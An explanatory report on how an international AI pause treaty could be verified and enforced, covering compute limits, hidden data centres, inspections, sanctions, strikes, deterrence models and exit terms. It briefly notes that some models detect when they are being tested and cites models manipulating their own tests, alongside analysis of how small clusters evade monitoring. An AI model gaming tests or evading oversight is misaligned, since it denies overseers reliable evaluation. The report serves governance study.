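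They find no clear threshold at which monitoring of declared chips would fail, because inspectors watch every chip regardless. They also find none for tracking new chips or refusing transfers to outsiders. Control over factories weakens if the threshold falls so far that a violation needs only simpler chips, which smaller, less conspicuous plants could make. But those plants would still be easier to find than the hidden data centres that matter at the same threshold, so the search for hidden chips would fail before control over factories does.

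Satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a modest building. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those of a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but only of the same exteriors, and they need permission to fly over.

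Electricity records also become much less useful below a certain cluster size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough for investigators to check. To find a cluster of 100 chips, they would have to consider millions of ordinary businesses that use similar amounts of electricity. Sales records, informants and building permits have no sharp cutoff, but they are less useful for small sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer documents.

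The next table sets these findings beside the draft's limits. The training times assume 40% use at every size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft's timetable for finding clusters | Recognisable from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | Day 1 | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | Day 10 | Hard to tell from other buildings |
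| 100 | 29 days | 10 months | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | Year 2 | No |

The draft is most vulnerable to clusters of roughly 100 to several thousand chips, which are big enough to carry out a banned run within a year but small enough for satellites to miss. A thousand chips are about one in 20,000 of the world's stock, so inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip to rule out a hidden cluster of that size. These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

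The estimate of 10,000 could be too pessimistic. It rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

A higher threshold would be easier to enforce. *A Narrow Path*, the plan by Miotti and colleagues, requires a licence for training from 10²⁵ FLOP but prohibits it only above 10²⁷. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷, and even 100,000 would need about ten months. But that threshold would also allow licensed runs about 26 times as large as the one that produced Llama 3.1 405B. Inspectors could enforce it by satellite only because it is high enough to permit much stronger models.

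With a threshold as low as 10²⁴, detection depends heavily on people who know about a secret project. The draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and offers them and their families asylum. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests adding rewards. The US financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum abroad probably matters more than the ban on retaliation, because a government with a secret AI project is unlikely to protect whoever exposed it.

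A tip could lead to a challenge inspection. Any party may request one, and the draft sets these terms:

- The Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus.
- The host country must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave.
- The host and the country that asked for the inspection must both accept the inspectors.
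- Inspectors may carry out at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country, unless the council changes the number.

With twenty visits, inspectors could follow up good tips but could not search a whole country. A bigger weakness is that the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own territory, so the draft also relies on the two countries' intelligence services. The Technical Body would have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered, and all parties would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites.

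Intelligence has exposed secret programmes before. The IAEA used information from member states when it investigated Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and it demanded a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about plutonium. But satellites and intercepted messages may not show what is happening inside a building. If China or the United States refused an inspection, the other would have reason to be suspicious but would not know whether the site contained a forbidden training run or an unrelated military secret. Other countries would be worse off because they would have no veto and no right to the full data.

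There is also little experience to draw on. According to Scher, no state has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Verifying limits on research

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. In the 2025 talk, Scher called verifying this ban one of the plan's weak points. The 2026 paper covers 28 measures that could help, but does not settle which research a treaty should prohibit.

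Few people can do AI research, which would help inspectors. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and Scher puts the number of relevant researchers in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview many of them, track where they work and station auditors in the companies most likely to break the rules. The United States has similarly kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Most researchers would stop if their work became a crime. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

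However, researchers could have done much of the work on the new methods behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, without coming under chip monitoring. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP, for around half of these methods. Eight H100-equivalents is half the draft's cluster limit, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of its reporting threshold.

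However, many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands, and some of the most important methods show their full benefit only in large models. A secret group would eventually want a bigger cluster to find out which of its ideas worked at scale. If it used a declared cluster, inspectors could review its training code for unfamiliar methods. Scher considers this one of the most valuable checks, because it would keep secret discoveries out of the world's largest data centres. It would not catch a group that had its own hidden cluster.

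Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvement. If models became more capable without using more training compute, developers would probably have found better methods or data. Such tests could justify an investigation but would prove little, because researchers cannot reliably predict how capable a model should be, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

Violations become harder to detect once AI systems do the research. A secret project would no longer need scarce human experts, so watching a few thousand people would reveal much less. It would need only chips and a capable model, and anyone who has the model can copy it. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, existing models did not seem capable of substantially advancing AI research on their own. That may no longer be true if Amodei is right about AI's recent role in building its successors.

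Inspectors would therefore have to check what models were working on, as well as whether anyone was training them. AI companies already scan their models' conversations for prohibited uses. Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list, but would find it much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the scans covered everything. Another option is to let chips run only approved models, but nobody can yet show reliably that a capable model is unable to do AI research. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists.

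Governments could soon set up whistleblower channels, interview researchers and collect periodic signed statements from company staff, although the statements would not stop a determined cheat. Automated code review would first need safeguards against AI reviewers missing violations or being tricked. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the more intrusive measures to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

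If the research ban failed, the rest of verification would also become harder, because better methods would let a secret project work with fewer chips at smaller sites.

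## What could be done to a state that cheats or refuses to join?

If inspectors or a foreign intelligence service found a hidden training run, other states would have to decide how to respond. The draft by Scher and colleagues lists responses that start with a request for an explanation and end with air strikes:

1. A country that suspects another notifies it, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The suspect must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation.
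2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the council. The council may ask the Technical Body for more documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve a challenge inspection.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, restrict the country's AI activities or make it give up AI hardware.
4. The council can also call for sanctions.
5. As a last resort, it can recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

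Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines, hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before using force. But because the council acts by consensus, it could punish the United States or China only if the accused government agreed.

Any party may take a Protective Action without the council's approval if it has credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the agreement, is building superintelligence or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the party must try sanctions and diplomacy first. The party must also limit harm to civilians where practical, publish its targets and the conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat has gone. It may not annex territory or pursue regime change. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

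The council reviews each action afterwards, but this also requires consensus, so the United States could bomb a data centre in a third country and then veto a finding that it had acted wrongly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the threat of force implicit. They make it explicit because they think a clear threat deters better and clear limits make abuse less likely.

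For countries that refuse to join, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes incentives first. Members would get access to shared computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical help and pay less of the cost. Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips or chip-making equipment, and members could ban imports of their AI services. Researchers who moved there to continue forbidden work would risk arrest. A country that joined and later withdrew would still face Protective Actions if it raced for superintelligence. The histories of North Korea and Iran are less encouraging than the team suggests when it calls them good examples of how the world can deal with such states.

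### Would a strike be self-defence?

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51, arguing that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every country and could arrive so quickly that self-defence might require pre-emptive action.

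The legal objection to a military strike is that training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. They usually trace this rule to an 1837 dispute over the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American waters. Under that standard, the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". The standard is hard to apply to a training run that might produce something dangerous months later, especially if the fear is of an accident rather than deliberate harm. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

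Members of a pause agreement could consent in advance to strikes on their own territory and promise not to retaliate. That would help, but the UN Charter overrides other treaties where they conflict, and a government could withdraw its consent when a strike was imminent. A country outside the agreement would not have consented to strikes or promised not to retaliate.

Governments don't always follow the strict reading. Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel called their February 2026 attack on Iran "pre-emptive". According to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026), they said they aimed to induce regime change as well as to hit the nuclear and missile programmes. MIRI's draft would forbid the aim of regime change. But a government at war decides for itself how far to go, and under the draft nobody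 could overrule the United States or China.

### The Security Council veto

International agencies have no armies, so they depend on their members to enforce their findings. The IAEA's Board can withdraw technical help from a state that breaks its commitments. It can also recommend that the agency's yearly assembly suspend the state's membership rights, which the assembly can do by a two-thirds vote. For anything stronger, the Board must report the state to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it.

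In September 2026 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Eight days later, the United States asked the Security Council to renew the mandate of the experts who monitor existing sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Observers saw the Board's referral as largely symbolic for the same reason, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

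The United States and China could each use this veto to protect themselves or an ally from penalties for breaking a pause. Abolishing the veto would not solve the problem, because attacking either country would risk nuclear war, and sanctions on economies so large would also hurt the countries imposing them. An international body can therefore compel a state only when the great powers are willing to press it. If the United States or China cheated, the other's most obvious response would be to resume its own AI development, which would end the pause.

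### Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran

Iraq is the clearest case of forced disarmament. It had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN commission then destroyed much of what remained. But Iraq repeatedly obstructed them and stopped cooperating in 1998. The inspectors left that December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and did not return until November 2002. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, claiming that Iraq still had banned weapons. American investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. Inspections had largely worked, but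 the US government did not believe it. A government could similarly attack a state over a secret AI project that did not exist.

North Korea escaped enforcement for longer. In March 1993, a month after the IAEA demanded a special inspection, it announced that it was leaving the NPT, but it suspended its exit after talks with the United States. Under a 1994 deal, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and withdrew from the NPT in January 2003. The IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council the next month, but the council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after the first North Korean nuclear test. The sanctions have been severe, yet North Korea has kept its weapons. In March 2024 Russia used its veto to end the work of the UN experts who monitored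 the sanctions.

Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons under threat of attack. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States prepared to strike the Syrian government. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan to remove the weapons, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Security Council backed the plan. By June 2014 about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country, but Syria had not declared everything. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people, and investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons blamed the government. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 and struck Syria again with Britain and France in 2018. The members of the convention suspended Syria's voting rights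 in 2021, eight years after it joined.

Iran's case is the longest, and it is still open. The dates below come mainly from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | An opposition group revealed two hidden nuclear sites. The IAEA found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the Security Council ordered it to stop enriching uranium. |
| 2015 | Iran agreed to cut its enriched uranium by 98% and its working centrifuges by two-thirds, and to admit inspectors to suspected sites within 24 days. In return it got relief from sanctions worth nearly $100 billion. |
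| 2018 | The United States left the deal and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. |
| June 2025 | The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach on 12 June. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 21 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. |
| September 2025 | Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions. |
| February 2026 | The United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader. A ceasefire in April and an interim deal in June did not end the exchange of strikes. |

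The 2015 Iran deal shows that sanctions and an offer to lift them can win real limits, but also that a great power can abandon such a deal. Under its terms, if a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would restore the sanctions instead of blocking them. This "snapback" restored the sanctions in 2025, but some governments have not accepted them. Russia calls the snapback illegal and, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), holds that the resolution behind the deal expired in October 2025. The sanctions remain in force, but there are no UN experts to report on who breaks them.

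The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, but they also left the IAEA knowing far less. In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*), and their only inspections in the previous quarter had been at an undamaged power station. Before the war Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, and nobody outside Iran has been able to verify what happened to it.

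The IAEA also doesn't know exactly where a fourth plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning.

Iran blames the attacks for the breakdown in monitoring, and the cancelled visit gives that argument some support. But the Board's complaint also concerns uranium traces at undeclared sites, a dispute that began years before the war. The Western governments also say that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors out. Euronews reports in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) that Iranian members of parliament are debating withdrawal from the NPT.

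In both Iraq and Iran, a long gap in inspections followed the bombing. A strike on a data centre might have the same effect. The attacker could destroy the chips it knew about, but the attacked government would have good reason to expel inspectors and hide the rest. Copies of the trained models could survive elsewhere. All four states were far weaker than the United States or China, so these cases probably overstate what enforcement could achieve against either.

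### Do treaties need enforcement clauses?

Four prominent crises are a poor guide to treaties in general, since treaties that work attract less attention. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (PNAS, 2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues gathered 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

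Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Of the treaty design features the study compared, only enforcement mechanisms had the potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing norms and expectations rather than through slower legal processes.

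The result is a reason to doubt a pause treaty that relies on promises, but it can't be used as the odds that such a treaty would fail, because it averages over very different agreements. When a government breaks a human rights treaty, other governments lose little and often do nothing. If it broke an AI pause, its rivals would see a threat to themselves and have a strong reason to respond. Treaties that nearly every country has joined are also hard to study, because few non-members remain for comparison.

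The success of trade treaties may be more relevant. Their members receive ongoing benefits, which the others can withdraw from a cheat without going to war. Access to AI chips could work the same way, as MIRI proposes, though only against countries that cannot make enough of their own. The finding about enforcement is less secure, since it refers only to "potential". The chemical weapons treaty Syria had joined provided for sanctions and referral to the Security Council, but these provisions did not stop the attack in 2017.

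### Threatening sabotage without a treaty

Some strategists would rely on the threat of force alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

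Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are easy to damage and no state would let a rival gain total dominance. They want governments to make this deterrence more stable by explaining how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

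This approach needs no signatures or international agency, and neither power can veto it. It also matches the reasoning of Katzke and Futerman, who expect a nuclear-armed state to attack a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds. The difficulties are practical:

- **Seeing the threat.** A nuclear test is hard to miss, but AI improves gradually, and a rival may not know which training run or research result is the dangerous one. If inspectors with legal access would struggle to find a hidden cluster, spies would too.
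- **Stopping the project.** The IAEA judged that the 2025 strikes had delayed Iran's programme by only months. AI developers can copy their models and spread the work over many sites, so a rival might have to attack again and again.
- **Being believed.** China may doubt that the United States would bomb a data centre on Chinese territory and risk nuclear war. Cyberattacks are less risky, but they may do less damage.
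- **Avoiding mistakes.** A government that fears being too late will act on weak evidence, as the invasion of Iraq showed.

MAIM also permits AI development up to a line that nobody has defined. It might discourage a final dash for superintelligence, but it would not by itself produce a pause. MIRI's draft depends on a similar threat, but governments would first agree on what is forbidden and have inspectors looking for it. That should reduce mistaken attacks, though it would not make attacking a great power any safer.

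### Warning signs agreed in advance

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who formerly chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes a narrower first step. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that Washington and Beijing will not come to trust each other but that neither benefits from losing control of AI, so they should agree in advance on warning signs and on which steps in development would slow or stop if those signs appeared. These could be signs such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, models getting better at manipulating their own tests, and unusual jumps in computing use.

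Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance pays. A simple calculation shows how the two depend on each other. Suppose that a state gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if others catch and stop it in time, which happens with probability d. Cheating does not pay if

d × L > (1 − d) × G, or d > G / (G + L).

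If a state gains 10 from cheating when it isn't caught and loses 40 when it is, a chance of being caught above 20% is enough to deter it. If the penalty is only 5, the chance must be above 67%. If the state believes superintelligence would bring it lasting dominance, worth 100, a penalty of 5 deters it only when the chance is above 95%. Because the United States and China are the hardest states to punish, an agreement between them needs better detection than one that binds smaller countries.

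If the two governments agreed on triggers beforehand, they would not have to negotiate limits during a crisis. Development could also continue until there was a specific reason to stop, which makes the proposal easier to accept than an immediate halt. But somebody would have to declare that a trigger had been reached, and several of Wagman's signs are visible only inside AI companies. The government whose company was ahead would have the most to lose from such a declaration and the best opportunity to dispute it. A rule like the snapback in the Iran nuclear deal could help. Once independent evaluators reported a warning sign, the limits would take effect automatically unless both governments voted to lift them.

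## How long could an agreement hold?

Even if every government complied at first, a pause could fail later. Better methods could make small training runs dangerous, a member could leave, the members could disagree about when to end the pause, or governments could abuse the powers it gave them. Scher and colleagues want a halt that can last for decades. In the main example of economist Li Gan's model, two rivals have reason to keep a voluntary pause going for about a year and a half.

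### Better methods wear down a fixed limit

A compute threshold limits how many operations a developer may use, but not what the developer can achieve with them. Suppose algorithmic progress divides the compute needed for a given capability by r each year. After n years, a legal run of C operations achieves what C × rⁿ operations would have achieved at the start. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of r = 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts r at about 6. The table applies both rates to the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

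| Years after the start | Equivalent at threefold a year | Equivalent at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ (27 times the limit) | 2.2 × 10²⁶ (216 times the limit) |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |

A legal training run could match Llama 3.1 405B after about two years at the sixfold rate. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also become less effective. To guard against the same capability, inspectors would have to lower it from 16 H100s to less than one within three years at the threefold rate, or two at the sixfold rate. They would then be monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider doubtful in practice and morally undesirable.

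The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on one capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then measured how capability rises with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, where the models in each family share a training recipe. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better recipes. Depending on the family, the result ranges from no gain to fiftyfold a year.

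Recent statements from Anthropic suggest that methods matter a great deal. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. The draft's limit is one hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods kept improving at the sixfold rate, a legal run could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in under three years. At the threefold rate, it would take just over four.

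The draft's research ban is meant to slow this progress. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to, at most, 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed by the same proportion, a sixfold yearly gain would shrink to about 20% a year, and the threshold would take ten years to weaken as much as it otherwise would in one. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first and AI models could do some of the work.

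A cap on training could slow research, because some methods show their full benefit only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would lose part of that benefit and could not test for it. But Davidson doubts that this effect would do much to restrain AI systems that were already speeding up AI research.

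Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would have little warning of a secret discovery of that size.

Governments would also have to define the forbidden research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to do this for a milder rule, a cap on the compute companies use to improve AI. They think the boundary is too fuzzy to draw exactly, so they would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little, and they treat work that needs little compute as negligible. These choices are reasonable for a rule meant to slow companies down, but a pause lasting decades could not ignore small experiments, which have produced many of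 the methods behind recent models.

### A shrinking time to respond

Gan asks how long two rivals would have reason to keep a pause if both could cheat. One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it learns from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up with a leader that has stopped after

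T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

- T is the catch-up time in months.
- δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 10.6% in the main example.
- G is the capability gap when the leader stops.
- a is the speed of the follower's own research.

The follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because as the gap closes it has less left to copy and must rely on its own research. Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project and infers from them that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

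In the full model, computing power also grows, doubling every six months even during the pause, but research capacity doubles only every year because of diminishing returns. Although both countries' AI stays frozen, a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner, so the victim has less time to find it and respond.

Each country then weighs four outcomes, to which Gan assigns illustrative values:

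- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 for a country that advances in secret and meets no response
- 1.0 for each if both race
- 0.6 for a country that waits while the other advances.

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both race. With monitoring, a country that catches a cheat in time restarts its own development, and both end up with 1.0. If p is the chance of catching the cheat in time, compliance pays when

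2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2, or p ≥ 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 32%.

Discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of one within the w months that countries have to respond is 1 − e^(−mw). That chance reaches 32% when m × w is about 0.383, so if the time to respond halves, monitoring must become twice as intense. But joining is voluntary, and a country will not join if monitoring costs it more than the 1.5 it gains from a pause. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, so m can be at most 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. At that level, the countries need at least about 6.9 months to respond.

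| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

Catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay for it. The date depends heavily on Gan's assumptions, as these variations show:

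| Change to the main example | Last month in which a pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| A secret advance by the leader also gets faster over time | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never worth starting |
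| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The result depends most on two assumptions. The first is that the cheat's computing power keeps growing, which is the only reason the time to respond shrinks. That time would stay the same if the agreement froze the stock of chips or if inspectors kept new chips out of secret projects. The second is that being overtaken for a time is a serious loss in itself, even though the leader in the main example would still reach the top level first if it restarted on schedule after 36 months. Given these assumptions, the date depends on the cost of monitoring and the value of each outcome. Gan chose those numbers for illustration and does not present 18.9 months as a forecast.

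Deterrence in this model is also weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats has a 68% chance of success. Countries comply only because cheating would leave them worse off on average. To cut the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, monitoring would have to be about six times as intense, which is more than three times the level either country would pay for.

Greater fear of AI does not always make the agreement stronger. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the main example with an 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and the pause is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

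Plan A includes a five-year pause. By Gan's reasoning, a pause that long would need cheaper monitoring, a faster response or a limit on chips.

### Leaving the agreement

MIRI's draft has no end date. A party may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula common in arms treaties, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or hand them over. Scher and colleagues know of little precedent for this demand. They include it because one country's exit could lead others to follow, and because North Korea left the NPT despite the penalties.

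*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends only four months' notice. It imagines a deal between China and NATO members, with some weaker countries outside it. If one of those countries acquired enough chips to catch up, the members would need to react before it could use them, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Finke's shorter notice period protects a member from a country that never joined, whereas MIRI's longer one protects the remaining members from a country that leaves.

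Neither clause would do much to keep the United States or China in the agreement. A great power that left because it feared losing an AI race would be unlikely to spend a year dismantling its own chips, and nobody could safely force it to. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although that treaty also had no end date. Notice of withdrawal would still be a useful warning, because the other side would not have to discover a secret project first.

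Scher and colleagues mention stronger options they left out of the draft. Each power could install switches that permanently shut down the other's clusters, new chips could stop working unless several governments renewed their licences, or countries could keep their main data centres on neutral territory. With these measures, leaving the agreement would hurt a country from the first day, but a government would have to let its rival disable hardware its economy and army might depend on.

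### Agreeing when to end it

Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight arms and environmental agreements, and none set out criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most deal only with a country that wants to leave early. A pause meant to end once AI is safe needs such criteria.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions: a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Governments could add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

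Finke rates the main types of condition as follows.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Does it track the real risk? | Can others check it? | Does it respect sovereignty? | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

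Conditions for ending a pause are harder to check when they track the danger more closely, and interested parties would try to influence whether any condition is met. For example, companies could meet a safety standard on paper without reducing the risk, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could deliberately cause AI incidents.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end.

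A deadlock would end the pause under Finke's design but prolong it under MIRI's. A government that wanted to resume under Finke's design could refuse every proposal and wait for the pause to expire. MIRI's design requires both the United States and China to consent to lifting the restrictions, so either could keep the pause in force after the danger had passed. MIRI's rule is safer if the main worry is restarting too early, but a government that could never get its rival's consent to resume would have a stronger reason to cheat or leave.

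Some supporters of Plan A object that MIRI's draft has no real exit plan. They argue that safety research advances faster when researchers can study more capable models, so a ban on building such models would slow the research needed to lift it. Defenders reply that an international body could approve new steps once developers had convincing safety evidence, and that people would know more by then than today's drafters do. The draft does specify who decides and roughly what they should look for. Its weakness is that during the halt, researchers could gather evidence only from existing or weaker models, which may not show whether safety methods work on stronger ones.

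### What would pile up during a pause

Another objection is that chips and ideas would accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump when it ended. Finke notes that developers who were confident an agreement would expire could use the remaining time to prepare.

At the growth rate Gan assumes, the world would have 64 times as much computing power after three years. If the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B grew by the same factor, the same training run would take about one day instead of 68. Finke would raise the limit in steps, but a developer with that much hardware could reach each new limit almost at once. The agreement would also need waiting periods between steps, long enough for evaluators to test what developers had built.

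Negotiators could limit chips more effectively than ideas. They could cap production, and companies might buy fewer chips anyway if they could not train new models. Old chips would also wear out. A research ban would stop most large experiments, but it could not stop people from thinking of methods to try later. The jump in AI capabilities after a pause would probably be smallest if governments kept the research ban in place while they raised the compute limit, but they would then have to keep policing research after the pause formally ended.

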